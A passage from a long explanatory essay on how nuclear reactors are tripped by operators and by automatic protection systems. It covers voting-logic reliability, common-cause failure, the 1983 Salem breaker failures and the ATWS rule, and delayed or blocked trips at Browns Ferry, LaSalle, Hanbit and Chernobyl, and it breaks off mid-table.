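(The table gives levels on a wider scale than the one used for the trip.) Crew T tripped 22 seconds later than crew R and had less water left, even though it started feed and bleed more than five minutes sooner after its trip. Each crew did only one run, so other differences could have contributed, but the direction fits the arithmetic. Crews Q and R also took longer than 13 minutes, so they would have missed the limit if they had waited for the automatic trip and then worked at the same pace.

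### How quickly and reliably crews trip

All four crews tripped the reactor by hand before the automatic trip, as the researchers had expected from the crews' training. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because if crews failed to do this half the time, four in a row would still succeed one time in sixteen. All the crews worked at one plant, where they practised a loss of feedwater at least every two years. They didn't know which scenario was coming, but anyone in a simulator expects something to go wrong.

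The study was an exercise in human reliability analysis (HRA), which estimates how likely people are to fail at a given task. Nine teams of analysts had predicted the crews' chances of failure without seeing the results. For the case in which a crew waited for the automatic trip, the estimates from eight of the nine teams were well within a factor of ten of each other. No crew waited, so nobody knows whether those estimates were right. Several teams used a method partly named after the Operator Reliability Experiments of the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body. The NRC has since developed another method, IDHEAS-ECA, because analysts were working on situations that the older methods did not cover.

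An earlier international study was larger, with 14 crews, but it did not score manual trips. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (2016), which compares the two studies, reports that some operators in the earlier study followed procedures literally even when this defeated a goal they understood. They waited for conditions to get worse until the plant met the written criterion. In one scenario the criterion for starting feed and bleed was a steam generator level below 12%, but two of the three level gauges had stuck just above 12% while the true level was zero. A crew that trusted those gauges and followed the criterion literally would never have started. In the ten scored runs, every crew, including those that were late, had started no later than 25 minutes after the steam generators ran dry. According to the paper, such scenarios are much harder than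 the ones analysts usually model, and are rare in real plants.

A manual trip criterion could fail in the same way. With a set number, the operator no longer has to make a hard decision, but can also delay a trip because the number hasn't been reached.

The best figures on speed still come from LaSalle. Weston and colleagues ran eight accident scenarios with twelve operator teams and timed each action from its cue. When operators backed up an automatic shutdown by pressing the scram buttons or turning the mode switch, the median time was 0.1 minutes, or roughly seven seconds on the fitted curve. The curve implies that about 5% of these actions would remain undone after 30 seconds, and under 1% after a minute.

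Operators were much slower to work a system by hand *before* it acted automatically. The median was 1.6 minutes, and the fitted curve suggests that about 12% would not yet have acted after five minutes. If a crew took 1.6 minutes to respond to a loss of feedwater, the protection system would trip the reactor first. The comparison is loose, however, because the slower group contains no manual trips, only tasks such as starting to cool the suppression pool, which a crew may reasonably leave for a minute.

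The seven-second figure comes from 82 observations of only twelve teams, so the same people often repeated the same movement. It measures a drilled response to an unmistakable cue, since the shutdown signal had already come, and doesn't include the time an operator takes to decide that there is a cue. Weston and colleagues had hoped to predict response times from ratings of how difficult each event was. Instructors and operators rated the drills immediately after running them, but their scores for a single drill often covered almost the whole scale, and the ratings were nearly useless as predictors of time.

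There is decent evidence that trained crews trip the reactor quickly on a clear signal, and some evidence that they trip early in an emergency they have practised. Neither simulator programme measured how often operators trip on judgement alone when they should.

### How licensing exams test the trip

Candidates are tested on tripping the reactor in both the written examination and the simulator. Written questions at Salem test whether candidates have memorised the order of the steps, and the wrong answers are plausible. A candidate who chooses the breaker pushbuttons before the main trip switches gets the question wrong, even though either might stop the reactor.

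In the simulator, examiners run a crew through a script of faults. The Fort Calhoun scenario starts at full power with a routine job, then adds a new fault about every ten minutes until the turbine trips and a safety valve sticks half open. The form sets targets for the number of events, including two to four abnormal events and one or two major ones. It also lists critical tasks with measurable limits. In this scenario, the automatic signal for emergency cooling fails, and an operator must start the cooling by hand after pressure falls to 1,600 pounds per square inch and before it reaches 1,350.

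Examiners test manual trips in the same way. In a 2020 Salem scenario, the reactor fails to trip on low steam generator level and both trip breakers stay closed. The critical task is to shut down the reactor by opening the supply breakers for the motor-generator sets. On the Monticello form, the senior operator must direct the scram, and the reactor operator must carry it out and report that the rods are in. Examiners also look for restraint when no trip is needed, as with the failed power monitor.

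Scripts like these work well for testing how candidates respond to missed setpoints and written criteria, because the exam's writers can decide the correct response beforehand. They work much less well for testing whether a candidate can judge that a reactor is in danger, because once the writers specify when the candidate should become worried, they are testing against a criterion again.

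## Automatic trips and what the operator adds to them

Engineers know in advance what should happen when a reading passes its setpoint, so they can build a circuit, the reactor protection system, that responds without a person. It handles the clearest cases faster than any crew could.

### From the sensor to the rods

At a Westinghouse plant, several sensors measure the water level in each steam generator. Each sensor feeds a comparator, called a bistable, which switches when the reading crosses the setpoint. A sensor and its comparator form a channel. Both trains of the protection system receive the output of every channel, and a logic circuit in each train counts how many channels have tripped. When the count is high enough, the circuit cuts power to the undervoltage coil in that train's breaker, and the rods drop.

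Engineers design most of these parts so that a fault has the same effect as a genuine trip signal. The Union of Concerned Scientists explains that a failed sensor usually puts its channel into the tripped state. That is the safe way to fail, but if one channel were enough to trip the reactor, a single broken sensor could shut down a healthy plant. Designers therefore require more than one channel to agree. The plant can then run with one channel tripped, and technicians can test the channels one at a time.

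Boiling-water plants commonly use an arrangement called "one out of two taken twice". Four sensors are split into two pairs. One tripped sensor trips its pair, and the reactor scrams when both pairs have tripped, so two tripped sensors scram the reactor only if they are in different pairs. The two signals can come from different measurements, such as high pressure in the reactor for one pair and high pressure in the containment (the sealed structure around the reactor) for the other.

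Measuring several effects of the same event gives further protection. When a pipe breaks inside the containment, the reactor's water level falls and the containment pressure rises. The pressure signal comes first after a small break, but either signal may come first after a large one. Even if every level sensor had the same fault, the pressure sensors could still trigger a scram.

### How voting changes the odds

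Suppose the channels fail independently, and each misses a real demand with probability p and is in a false trip at any given moment with probability q.

With one-out-of-two voting, either channel can trip the reactor. The system misses a demand only if both channels miss it, which has probability p². But a false trip in either channel shuts the reactor down, so the chance of a false trip is about 2q.

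With two-out-of-three voting, the system fails to trip if any two channels miss. If each channel misses with probability p, the chance of this is about 3p², because there are three possible pairs. Any two false trips will shut the reactor down, so if each channel trips falsely with probability q, the chance of a false shutdown is about 3q².

With two-out-of-four voting, any two channels can trip the reactor, so the system fails to trip it only if at least three channels miss. If each channel misses with probability p, the probability of this is about 4p³, because there are four ways to pick three channels from four. A false reactor trip requires two channels to trip falsely. If each does so with probability q, the probability of a false reactor trip is about 6q², because there are six possible pairs.

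At p = q = 0.01, the exact values are:

| Voting scheme | Chance of missing a real demand | Chance of a false trip |
|---|---|---|
| Single channel | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| One out of two | 0.0001 | 0.0199 |
| Two out of three | 0.000298 | 0.000298 |
| Two out of four | 0.00000397 | 0.000592 |

One-out-of-two voting is good at catching real demands but doubles the false trips of a single channel. Two-out-of-three voting has fewer misses and fewer false trips than a single channel. Two-out-of-four misses about 75 times fewer demands than two-out-of-three but has about twice as many false trips. The boiling-water arrangement has a miss probability of about 2p² and a false-trip probability of about 4q², or 0.0002 and 0.0004, so it trips falsely a little less often than two-out-of-four but misses about 50 times as often.

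### Common-cause failure

The table assumes that the channels fail independently, which isn't quite true of real channels. A common-cause failure is a single fault that disables several supposedly independent channels at once. For example, a technician may calibrate all four sensors against the same faulty gauge, or relays from the same batch may stick in cold weather. Voting doesn't protect against these failures because the channels go wrong together.

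A simple model splits each channel's misses into an independent part and a shared part, where a shared miss affects every channel at once. Suppose 5% of each channel's misses are shared. At p = 0.01, the probability of a shared miss is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, whatever the voting scheme. The independent part is 0.0095 for each channel, and the same formulas as before apply to it.

| Voting scheme | Misses, all independent | Misses, 5% shared |
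|---|---|---|
| One out of two | 0.0001 | 0.00059 |
| Two out of three | 0.000298 | 0.00077 |
| Two out of four | 0.00000397 | 0.00050 |

With shared causes included, two-out-of-four voting misses about 127 times as many demands as the independent calculation predicted. One-out-of-two voting misses only about 17% more demands than two-out-of-four, compared with 25 times as many under the independent calculation. A fifth or sixth channel would change almost nothing, because shared causes alone produce a miss probability of 0.0005. Even if only one in a thousand channel misses had a shared cause, shared causes would still account for most of the failures of a two-out-of-four system.

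The 5% is an assumption, and the true figure is hard to estimate. Reliability analysts have worked out which parts matter most, and the NRC's 2003 review, *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Anticipated Transient Without Scram Rule*, lists them: the comparators, the logic relays, the cards that power the undervoltage coils, the trip breakers, and the rods with their drive mechanisms. Adding sensors would not help if two trip breakers jammed.

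### Salem Unit 1, February 1983

Both trip breakers jammed at Salem 1 after almost ten years of warnings. In December 1973 a trip breaker at the H. B. Robinson plant failed a routine test because of friction in the linkage of its undervoltage device. Westinghouse, which made the breakers, then advised plants to clean them and lightly lubricate the linkage, at first every six months. Connecticut Yankee, Prairie Island, St. Lucie and Salem itself also reported breakers that stuck. According to the NRC's *Bulletin 83-01* (1983), only one breaker of the pair had failed in each of those cases, so the other could still trip the reactor.

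Dircks (1983) told the NRC's commissioners in *Salem Restart Status Report* that Salem's owner had no maintenance procedure for the breakers and had done no preventive maintenance on them since installing them. After a breaker stuck at Unit 2 on 6 January 1983, technicians cleaned, lubricated and readjusted the undervoltage devices on Unit 1 as well, with a Westinghouse representative supervising. The work orders classed the job as not safety related and not needing a quality assurance review, and the work did not follow Westinghouse's latest recommendations. On 20 February both breakers opened properly when the reactor tripped.

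Two days later, Unit 1 was starting up at 20% power when the water level in a steam generator began to fall quickly. An operator tripped the reactor by hand. *Licensee Event Report* (Frahm, 1983), the company's account to the NRC, put the manual trip about three seconds after an automatic trip signal that had failed to open either breaker. The company restarted the plant without noticing the failure, because the reactor had shut down and the investigation concentrated on why the operator had needed to trip it.

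On 25 February, the unit was starting up again, at 12% power, when the level fell to the same setpoint. Both breakers again stayed shut. This time the crew tripped the reactor by hand 25 seconds after the signal, according to Frahm's report on the second event. The NRC's bulletin, issued the same day, gave "about 30 seconds", probably a rounder figure for the same interval.

The bulletin also mentioned the trip of 22 February, noting that the manual and automatic signals had come too close together to show which had opened the breakers. An NRC team arrived on the 26th and asked about it. The company then checked the computer printout from the 22nd, which had been available for four days, and found that the breakers had not responded to the automatic signal. The NRC later fined the owner $850,000, its largest fine at that time, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories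 #106*.

The manual trip worked on both days because the switch also acted on the shunt trip coils, while the automatic signal went only to the undervoltage devices. This shut down the reactor, but it also hid the fault, because opening the breakers through the shunt coils does not show whether the undervoltage devices work.

Testing had a similar gap. The company exercised the breakers every week through the shunt coil but tested each undervoltage device only once every two months. The NRC told other plants with these breakers to test the undervoltage device within 24 hours, separately from the shunt trip, unless they had done so in the previous five days.

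Investigators did not identify a single cause of the jamming. Dircks listed dust, missing lubricant, wear, corrosion from the wrong lubricant in January, and more frequent operation than the designers had intended. Wear was the most likely main cause, and neglect sped it up. One of the Unit 1 breakers also needed 38 ounces of force to trip, and Westinghouse would have rejected a new one that needed more than 31. All of these causes could act on both breakers, which shared a design, a room and a maintenance history. The breakers were a one-out-of-two system, so either could trip the reactor alone, but common-cause failure disabled both of them twice in four days.

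### What the crew had been told to do

Interviews after the event showed that Salem's operators did not generally trip the reactor as soon as an alarm indicated that an automatic trip was due. Their procedure didn't tell them to. It required a manual trip if the automatic one had failed, as indicated by power staying high or the rods not going in. An operator following it would therefore look at the alarm, then check the power and the rods before tripping the reactor manually.

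The NRC made the company change this before restarting the reactor. Operators now had to trip the reactor by hand as soon as they had positive indication of a trip signal from the protection system, without first assessing the rest of the plant. The company proposed to define positive indication as an alarm on the panel that records which trip signal arrived first, together with lights on a second panel showing that enough channels were still tripped.

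The second panel mattered because the first one stays lit after the condition has cleared. A reading might reach its setpoint too briefly to open the breakers and still leave an alarm on. The NRC staff thought that unnecessary manual trips based on the alarm alone would be acceptable, and about as rare as failures of the trip system itself.

### The rule on failures to scram

Regulators had been studying failures to scram since at least 1973, the date of the earliest report cited in the NRC's *Item A-9*, but they could not agree how likely one was. Estimates in a 1978 study ranged from 3 to 110 failures per million demands for a scram, depending partly on whether analysts counted naval reactors.

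Estimates of how often automatic trips fail still differed after Salem. NRC staff counted one failure in 4,975 demands at Westinghouse plants up to 1983, or about 200 per million. A later NRC study modelled the protection system part by part, with failure data from 1984 to 1995 that excluded Salem, and got 21 per million. Extending the simple count to 1995 gives one failure in 10,182 demands, or about 98 per million, nearly five times the modelled figure. A count based on a single event could easily be several times too high or too low, and this one treats Salem as one failure though the breakers failed on two separate days. The model, however, can leave out ways of failing that nobody thought to include.

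The Commission published its rule, 10 CFR 50.62, in June 1984, largely because nobody could show that the trip system was reliable enough. The rule required plants to have equipment, independent of the trip system, that would limit the damage if that system failed.

At pressurised-water plants, the rule requires separate equipment that automatically trips the turbine and starts the backup feedwater pumps. This works because power usually falls by itself if the reactor fails to trip. Water in the core slows neutrons down, which makes them more likely to cause fission, but as the water heats up it becomes less dense and slows them less effectively. Tripping the turbine and adding feedwater keep enough water in the steam generators to carry away the heat the reactor still produces. The danger is a spike in coolant pressure, which the staff wanted to keep below 3,200 pounds per square inch.

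Pressurised-water plants built by Combustion Engineering and Babcock & Wilcox also had to install a second, independent scram system, because their designs could spend up to half of each fuel cycle in a state where hotter water did not reduce power enough to limit the spike. The rule requires boiling-water plants to have a separate way to insert the rods, an automatic trip of the pumps that circulate water through the core (less flow lets more steam form, which lowers power), and a minimum capacity for injecting boron.

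In December 1984 the NRC decided not to require a second scram system at Westinghouse plants, the kind that had failed to trip, because it expected them to be in the unfavourable state for only about 1% of the fuel cycle. They instead got a cheaper remedy for the particular fault, which gave the automatic system a second way to open the breakers, through the shunt coil, as the NRC recorded in its later analysis of the Salem 2 trip.

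According to the NRC's record of a meeting on the lessons of Salem, W. Kerr asked how the new hardware the task force proposed would fix the poor maintenance and poor management it had blamed. The objection is fair, because an owner who neglects one scram system can neglect a second. But the second system would have different parts, which would not all wear out in the same way at the same time, and maintenance is hard to guarantee by regulation. The Commission recommended a reliability programme for the trip system but did not require one.

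The 2003 review estimated how much risk remained by multiplying three numbers: automatic scrams per reactor per year, the chance that the trip system fails, and the chance that the other equipment then fails to limit the damage. For Westinghouse plants the calculation is

0.5 × 0.000021 × 0.047 ≈ 0.0000005 per year,

or about one in two million. The staff had expected 4 × 0.00003 × 0.048, which is about 12 times higher. Most of the improvement came from the first number. Plants were having an eighth as many automatic scrams, so the trip system had fewer chances to fail.

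### Why the manual path needs its own equipment

None of those calculations credits the operator with tripping the reactor. When NRC staff developed the rule, they held that nobody should rely on operator action, including a manual scram, in the first ten minutes of an accident. Westinghouse plant owners objected that operators were highly trained to trip the reactor and had done so at Salem within 30 seconds.

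The NRC answered with figures from its own study, in which allowing for a manual trip cut the failure rate by a factor of about four, from 21 to 4.9 in a million. The lower figure already assumed that operators trip the reactor 99% of the time when a trip signal is present and half the time when there is none.

An operator who succeeds 99 times in 100 reduces failures only fourfold because the manual switch shares equipment with the automatic system. If the two were completely separate, an operator who failed one time in 100 would cut the failure rate from 21 to 0.21 in a million. But if one in five automatic failures also disables the manual switch, for example because the breakers are mechanically stuck, the operator can do nothing about that fifth. The combined rate is then 21 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01), or about 4.4 in a million. The NRC's more detailed model gives a similar result. With so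 much shared equipment, training the operator to perfection would barely lower the rate further.

The backups share less equipment with the automatic trip system. Cutting power to the motor-generator sets still relies on the rods falling, and at some plants the operator can't do it from the control room. Injecting boron does not rely on the rods, which don't always insert as they should. In 1980 the protection system at Browns Ferry 3 in Alabama sent its signal correctly, but the rod drives did not respond properly, and the crew needed four tries over nearly 15 minutes to insert the rods. In July 1997, eight of the 61 control rods at Three Mile Island dropped more slowly than normal because deposits had built up in their mechanisms.

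An operator also needs information from a source other than the failed system. The 2003 review notes that a failure to trip is hard to recognise when the fault also keeps the trip lights from coming on. The opposite problem occurred at Nine Mile Point 2 in New York, where a loss of instrument power removed the display of rod positions. The rods were in, but the crew could not confirm it and had to use the failure-to-scram procedure. While following it, they lowered the reactor's pressure without anticipating that this would let pumps inject cold water, which can cause a power surge. This did no harm because the reactor was already shut down.

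Operators also have little time to act. The staff calculated that if a reactor failed to trip and nobody acted, coolant pressure would pass the limit in 47 seconds at a Combustion Engineering plant, 70 seconds at a Babcock & Wilcox plant and 100 seconds at a Westinghouse plant. Salem's crew took 25 seconds, but the reactor was at low power and operators were already standing at the right panel for the start-up. At full power they might still have acted soon enough, but with less time for a second attempt.

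### Bypasses during tests and start-up

The crew sometimes has to switch off part of the protection system, because technicians cannot test a channel without disturbing it and some trips make sense only at certain power levels.

Testing changes the voting. If technicians bypass one channel of a two-out-of-four system, so it cannot vote for a trip, the other three work as two-out-of-three. At p = 0.01, the chance of missing a real demand rises from about 4 in a million to about 300 in a million. If they put the channel into the tripped state instead, any one of the other three can trip the reactor. The chance of a miss drops to one in a million, but the chance of a false trip rises to about 3%. A tripped channel is therefore safer for the public, while a bypass makes needless shutdowns less likely. Technical specifications limit how many channels may be out at once and for how long.

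Start-up also requires bypasses, because some trips would otherwise keep the reactor from starting or reaching normal power. At Westinghouse plants, very sensitive neutron detectors can trip the reactor at a tiny fraction of full power, to catch a runaway start-up. Operators block this trip by hand, but an interlock lets them do so only after less sensitive detectors have begun to register neutrons. The system automatically blocks other trips, such as the one for low coolant pressure, below about 10% power and restores them above it.

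These bypasses are legitimate because the designers analysed them in advance, interlocks limit when the crew can use them, and the control room staff know about them. *Chapter 7* (2007), part of the safety report for the Surry plant in Virginia, puts the operating staff in control of all testing, maintenance and calibration so that they can judge abnormal readings properly. A crew has none of these protections if it disables trips to get through a test the designers never analysed, as happened at Chernobyl in 1986.

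### How many scrams are manual

The average American reactor had six automatic scrams in 1980, four in 1983 and more than five in 1985. From 1997 the average was about 0.5 a year, and 59 reactors had none in 1999. According to the 2003 review, including manual scrams would about double that later average. This means that roughly half of all scrams at American plants in the late 1990s were manual, or about one every two years at each reactor. The estimate is rough and more than 25 years old, so it is a poor guide to the proportion today.

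The review also notes that the manual share had grown since 1984. Automatic scrams had fallen by a factor of eight, so the manual share would have grown even if operators had tripped reactors as often as before.

### Relief from the decision, and the habit of waiting

Supporters of automation can argue that it takes the hardest decision away from the operator. Hanauer (1982), in *The Human Factor in Nuclear Power Plant Safety*, described how plants around the world divide the work. Machines take the immediate actions, such as stopping the chain reaction, and people control the slower removal of decay heat. During an abnormal event, the crew monitors the automatic actions and performs the manual ones. This division is sensible because pressure rises quickly after a failure to trip. Questions from managers also can't delay an automatic trip, as they might delay an operator's.

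Automatic trips relieve the operator of the decision to shut down only in cases that have a setpoint, and the operator still has to decide the cases that call for judgement. Someone also had to weigh false trips against missed ones when choosing each setpoint, but they did so months earlier in an office, with calculations to hand.

The evidence is thin, but it suggests that operators wait for an automatic trip mostly when their instructions or training lead them to. Critics can reply that operators will wait whenever they know an automatic trip is coming, and point to Salem, where operators waited for signs that the automatic trip had failed before they acted. But those operators were following a written procedure, which the NRC was able to change in weeks. Three days earlier, an operator at the same plant had seen the water level falling and tripped the reactor within seconds of the trip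 signal, apparently without waiting to see what the protection system would do. All four simulator crews in the NRC's 2016 study tripped the reactor by hand before the automatic trip.

The events of 22 February point to a different habit, probably harder to change. After the operator successfully tripped the reactor by hand, everyone assumed that the automatic trip had worked too. The operator's correct action hid the failure, and the plant restarted with both trip breakers unable to respond to an automatic signal. A faster manual trip would not have revealed this. Somebody had to read the printout before the restart and check whether the breakers had opened on the automatic signal or only when the operator turned the switch.

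## Accidents and incidents in which trips were delayed or blocked

At Salem 1 in 1983, the automatic trip failed and the operators tripped the reactor manually. At Browns Ferry in 1975, LaSalle in 1988 and Hanbit in 2019, the trip system worked, but crews left a troubled reactor running for anywhere from a few minutes to most of a day. At Chernobyl in 1986, the operators had switched off several protections before the accident began. At Three Mile Island in 1979, they cut back emergency cooling after the reactor had tripped normally.

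### Browns Ferry, 1975

On 22 March 1975, Units 1 and 2 at Browns Ferry in Alabama were at full power. Under the control room, in the room where the control cables fan out to the two reactors, workers were sealing air leaks with foam rubber and using a candle to find the draughts. At about 12:20 the foam caught fire, and the draught pulled the flames through a hole in the wall into the reactor building. According to the NRC's *Bulletin 75-04A* (1975), the workers fought the fire on their own side of the wall and apparently did not realise that it was spreading on the other.

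The control room operators learned of the fire about 15 minutes late. *The Fire at the Brown's Ferry Nuclear Power Station* (Comey, 1976), written for the campaign group Friends of the Earth, gives the fullest account of that hour. Its commentary is hostile to the plant, but much of the article quotes the official investigations. The plant's emergency procedure listed two telephone numbers for reporting a fire, one of which both set off the alarm and rang the Unit 1 operator's telephone. A guard rang the shift engineer's office instead, and the alarm sounded only when the shift engineer dialled that number to reach the operator.

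At 12:40, five minutes after the alarm, the Unit 1 operator noticed that all the emergency cooling pumps had started on their own. Lights on the board brightened, dimmed and went out, and smoke came from beneath the emergency cooling panel. He switched off the equipment he judged unnecessary, but it started again. This went on for about ten minutes, until reactor power began to drop for no reason he could see. He reduced the flow from the pumps that drive water through the core. At 12:51 those pumps stopped, and he tripped the reactor. The Unit 2 operator, a few feet away, shut down his reactor at 13:00, when its power was also falling and scram alarms were coming in.

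The operator tripped Unit 1 himself, 31 minutes after the fire started and 11 minutes after the first strange behaviour in the control room. He had the switch in front of him throughout, and Comey does not mention anyone telling him to wait.

The delay mattered because the fire was destroying the equipment needed to cool the reactor. The NRC's *Cable Tray Fire Causes Extensive Damage at Browns Ferry*, an entry in a catalogue of accident precursors, dates the loss of the electrical boards that powered the cooling systems to 12:54, three minutes after the trip. If the operator had tripped the reactor at 12:40, he would have had about 14 minutes of working equipment to remove decay heat when it was strongest. The fire would still have disabled that equipment eventually. The water in Unit 1 fell from its usual 200 inches above the fuel to 48 inches, but the core stayed covered.

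The reactor itself apparently seemed normal until shortly before 12:51, although in hindsight the smoking panel and the pumps restarting on their own look like reason enough to trip it. Pumps that start for no apparent reason usually point to a false signal, which operators are trained to check, and the operator had no way of knowing that the cables were burning on the other side of a wall.

In its bulletin, the NRC asked other plants to include in their emergency procedures the minimum protective actions that such an event requires, giving a scram as its example. *Recommendations Related to Browns Ferry Fire* (Collins, Levine and colleagues, 1976), the report of a special review group, concentrated on protecting plants from fire. Better fire protection would have kept the operator from facing the problem.

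### LaSalle 2, 1988

On 9 March 1988 a technician at the LaSalle plant in Illinois opened the wrong valves while testing a water-level instrument. The pressure pulse made other instruments register a low level, which stopped both pumps that circulate water through the core. The designers had included this automatic stop as a defence against a failure to scram. Unit 2's power fell from 84% to about 40% without its control rods moving.

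Boiling-water reactors can become unstable at high rod positions and low flow. Extra steam lowers power, less steam then forms, and power rises again. Engineers describe these swings with a decay ratio, roughly the size of one swing divided by the size of the one before it. The swings die away if the ratio is below 1 and continue indefinitely if it is 1. General Electric, which designed the reactor, had calculated a ratio of 0.60 for this core. The sudden drop in power then caused the heaters that warm the returning water to shut off automatically, and the colder water pushed the reactor further towards instability.

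Between four and five minutes after the pumps stopped, the operators saw power swinging between 25% and 50% every two or three seconds. The actual swings were much larger, but the pens on the control room recorders moved too slowly to show them. A faster recorder, which the crew could not see, showed power going from 20% to about 95% and back.

The operators understood what was happening, but did not know what to do about it. According to the NRC's *Augmented Inspection Team Report* (1988), they considered four ways out:

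- They could drive the rods in by the normal sequence, but the first rods to move would have had little effect.
- They could insert a special group of stronger rods, but the procedure for that covered only a loss of feedwater heating, and they were unsure whether it applied.
- They could restart a circulation pump, which would also have left the unstable region, though the jump in power might have tripped the reactor anyway.
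- They could scram.

The operators tried to start the pump because they "did not want to scram the plant if they did not have to", but it failed. The shift engineer, who had reached the control room partway through the event, ordered a manual scram at about 17:39. Before anyone could carry out the order, the reactor tripped automatically at 17:39:25 on a power reading of 118%. This was a little over six and a half minutes after the pumps had stopped and two minutes after the first low-power alarm from the detectors inside the core.

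The automatic trip was less dependable than this suggests. One trip acts when power exceeds a limit that falls as coolant flow falls, and with both pumps stopped the limit was 51%. Because heat takes about six seconds to get out of the fuel, that trip uses a running average of power over about the same time. The average never went above 45%, so the trip never acted. The reactor tripped on a separate high-power limit that uses the signal without averaging.

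That signal is an average across the core. At some foreign reactors, different regions had swung out of step, so high readings in one place cancelled low ones elsewhere. If this had happened at LaSalle, power in part of the core could have gone much higher before the reactor tripped. LaSalle's fuel was undamaged because its heat output lagged far behind the power swings.

The inspection team found no violations. It judged the operators' response prompt and within the bounds of their procedures and training, but found both the procedures and the training inadequate. General Electric had advised plants in 1984 to insert control rods immediately after losing a circulation pump. The plant's owner had not added this advice to its procedures, partly because the calculated decay ratio of 0.60 made an oscillation look unlikely. The technical specifications required the crew to immediately begin measures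 that would shut the reactor down within six hours, but the crew had only seven minutes. The crew also could not have rehearsed the event, because the training simulator could not reproduce it, as the company found when it tried afterwards.

*AEOD Concerns Regarding the Power Oscillation Event at LaSalle 2 (BWR-5)* (Kauffman and Lanik, 1988) described the oscillations as of a size the operators had not anticipated. This is slightly at odds with the inspection team's finding that the crew recognised the instability very well. Both are probably right, since the crew expected oscillations but not of this size.

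Weston and colleagues timed LaSalle crews in drills that gave them an unmistakable signal to respond to. On 9 March, no system had yet tripped the reactor, and the crew had to decide for itself whether conditions were bad enough to trip it.

Before the NRC allowed a restart, it required a standing order to trip the reactor by hand whenever both pumps stopped. Had that order been in force earlier, the crew would have tripped the reactor in the first minute, before any oscillation began. The permanent rules under discussion were somewhat looser. Under them, operators would insert strong rods at once and trip the reactor as soon as anyone suspected instability. The NRC also sent the industry a bulletin about oscillations. In August 1992 another boiling-water plant, Washington Nuclear Plant 2, had oscillations similar enough that the NRC sent a team. The team's findings are in the NRC's *Inspection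 Report 50-397/92-30*.

### Hanbit 1, 2019

On 10 May 2019 staff at Hanbit 1, a pressurised-water reactor in South Korea, were measuring how strongly the control rods affected the chain reaction. This test is done at very low power, and the technical specifications capped power at 5%. An operator's mistake left one rod out of step with the others, and a rod stuck while staff tried to correct this. Staff then carelessly withdrew a whole group of rods, and at 10:31 power climbed rapidly to 18.06%. The heat raised the water level in the steam generators past a setpoint, which shut off the main feedwater and started the backup pumps.

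In the event described in *Auxiliary feedwater system actuation and manual reactor trip*, the specification required an immediate shutdown by opening the reactor trip breakers. The operator saw the surge and drove the rods back in instead, and power dropped to about zero. The crew formally shut the reactor down about 11 hours later. The event report, published on the website of Laka, a Dutch documentation centre on nuclear energy, attributes the missed trip to "insufficient understanding" of the specification and to a meeting that the staff had skipped at the shift change.

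The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International gives a harsher account. It reported that the company that runs the plant shut it down only on the orders of experts from the Korea Institute of Nuclear Safety, who arrived that afternoon and found that the plant was breaking its own operations manual. The regulator had testimony that someone without an operator's licence had moved the control rods. The head of power generation, who held a supervisor's licence and was responsible for the test, had not given proper instructions or oversight. The company said staff "hadn't known that it was necessary to immediately shut down the reactor" above the limit.

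The two accounts agree on why the operator did not trip the reactor but differ on how the eventual shutdown came about. The event report says the reactor was shut down for inspection and investigation, and does not mention an order. The reported time also varies slightly. *Hanbit-1 Shutdown / South Korea Says It Has Expanded Investigation* (Dalton, 2019) reports that the regulator gave it as almost 12 hours, and that special judicial police were investigating a reactor for the first time in South Korea's history.

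Ignorance was a convenient explanation for a company facing possible criminal liability, because knowingly breaking the rule would have looked worse. But the event report also attributed the violation to ignorance, and the regulator's interim findings describe a crew that poorly understood what it was doing. *Hanbit-1 Incident / South Korea's Regulator Says Human Error Was To Blame* (Dalton, 2019) summarises press reports that workers had miscalculated the reactor's power and mishandled the rods.

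Ignorance of the specification explains the first few minutes much better than the next 11 hours. An operator watching power surge has no time to look it up, but somebody could have read it by early afternoon. Either nobody checked, or somebody did and thought that a reactor already back at zero power no longer needed tripping. The published accounts do not establish which happened.

The operator's decision to drive the rods in had some merit. It stopped the surge, and nobody was hurt and nothing leaked. But it relied on people to move the rods correctly, minutes after they had failed to do so. Opening the breakers would have dropped every rod that was free to fall. The crew had also just taken the reactor to more than three times its limit without meaning to, so they could not reliably vouch for the state of the plant.

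### Chernobyl 4, 1986

At Chernobyl the crew tripped the reactor, and the trip probably helped to destroy it. The first Soviet account, in August 1986, blamed the operators almost entirely, and an advisory group to the IAEA found it plausible. In *The Chernobyl Accident* (IAEA, 1992), the group drew on new Soviet reports and shifted much of the blame to the reactor's design.

The Chernobyl accident happened during a test of whether a turbine could keep some of the cooling pumps running as it slowed down. The crew began lowering power on 25 April 1986, and by noon the reactor was at half power. According to Dyatlov's *How it was* (1991), the grid dispatcher then forbade any further reduction because another power station was late starting up. Dyatlov was the plant's deputy chief engineer and the senior officer on the night of the accident, and he later served four years in prison.

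The reduction resumed late in the evening. At 00:28 on 26 April power collapsed to about 1% of normal, for reasons that investigators never established. At low power, xenon builds up in the fuel and absorbs neutrons. The operators withdrew nearly all the control rods to compensate, but could only get back to 200 megawatts of heat. They went ahead with the test, although its programme called for 700 megawatts.

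The operators started the test at 01:23:04. The pumps slowed, and more of the water in the core boiled. In this type of reactor, the RBMK, extra steam could raise power instead of lowering it, and the effect was strong because the control rods were so far out. Someone pressed the scram button at 01:23:40 on the shift foreman's order. Three seconds later, power had passed 530 megawatts and was still climbing, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events*.

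#### Why the trip added power

Each RBMK control rod had a length of graphite hung below its absorbing section. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than the cooling water, which it kept out of the channel when the operators withdrew the absorber. With the rod fully withdrawn, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water below it. When the rod started to drop, the graphite pushed that water out of the bottom of the channel. This briefly reduced absorption in the lower part of the core, and the chain reaction there grew.

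The absorbing section, meanwhile, was only entering the top edge of the core, where a short movement has little effect. Full insertion took 18 seconds, compared with two to three seconds at the American plants whose limits are quoted earlier. Because almost all the rods were at the top, the scram could at first add power faster than it removed it.

Specialists had discovered this in 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. The chief designer told the other plants and promised changes that he never made. People seem to have believed that the conditions in which it mattered would never arise.

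The IAEA group thought the scram was probably, but not certainly, a decisive factor. The World Nuclear Association describes another view, that the slowing pumps and the loss of xenon as it burned up had started the runaway before the rods moved. The IAEA group considered the question less important than it seems, because a shutdown system that could have caused the accident was unacceptable whether or not it did.

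#### Which protections the crew had switched off

In 1986, much of the blame for the Chernobyl accident was placed on the operators' decisions to disable protections. By 1992, it had emerged that most of those steps were permitted.

| What the crew did | Whether the rules allowed it | Effect, in the IAEA group's view |
|---|---|---|
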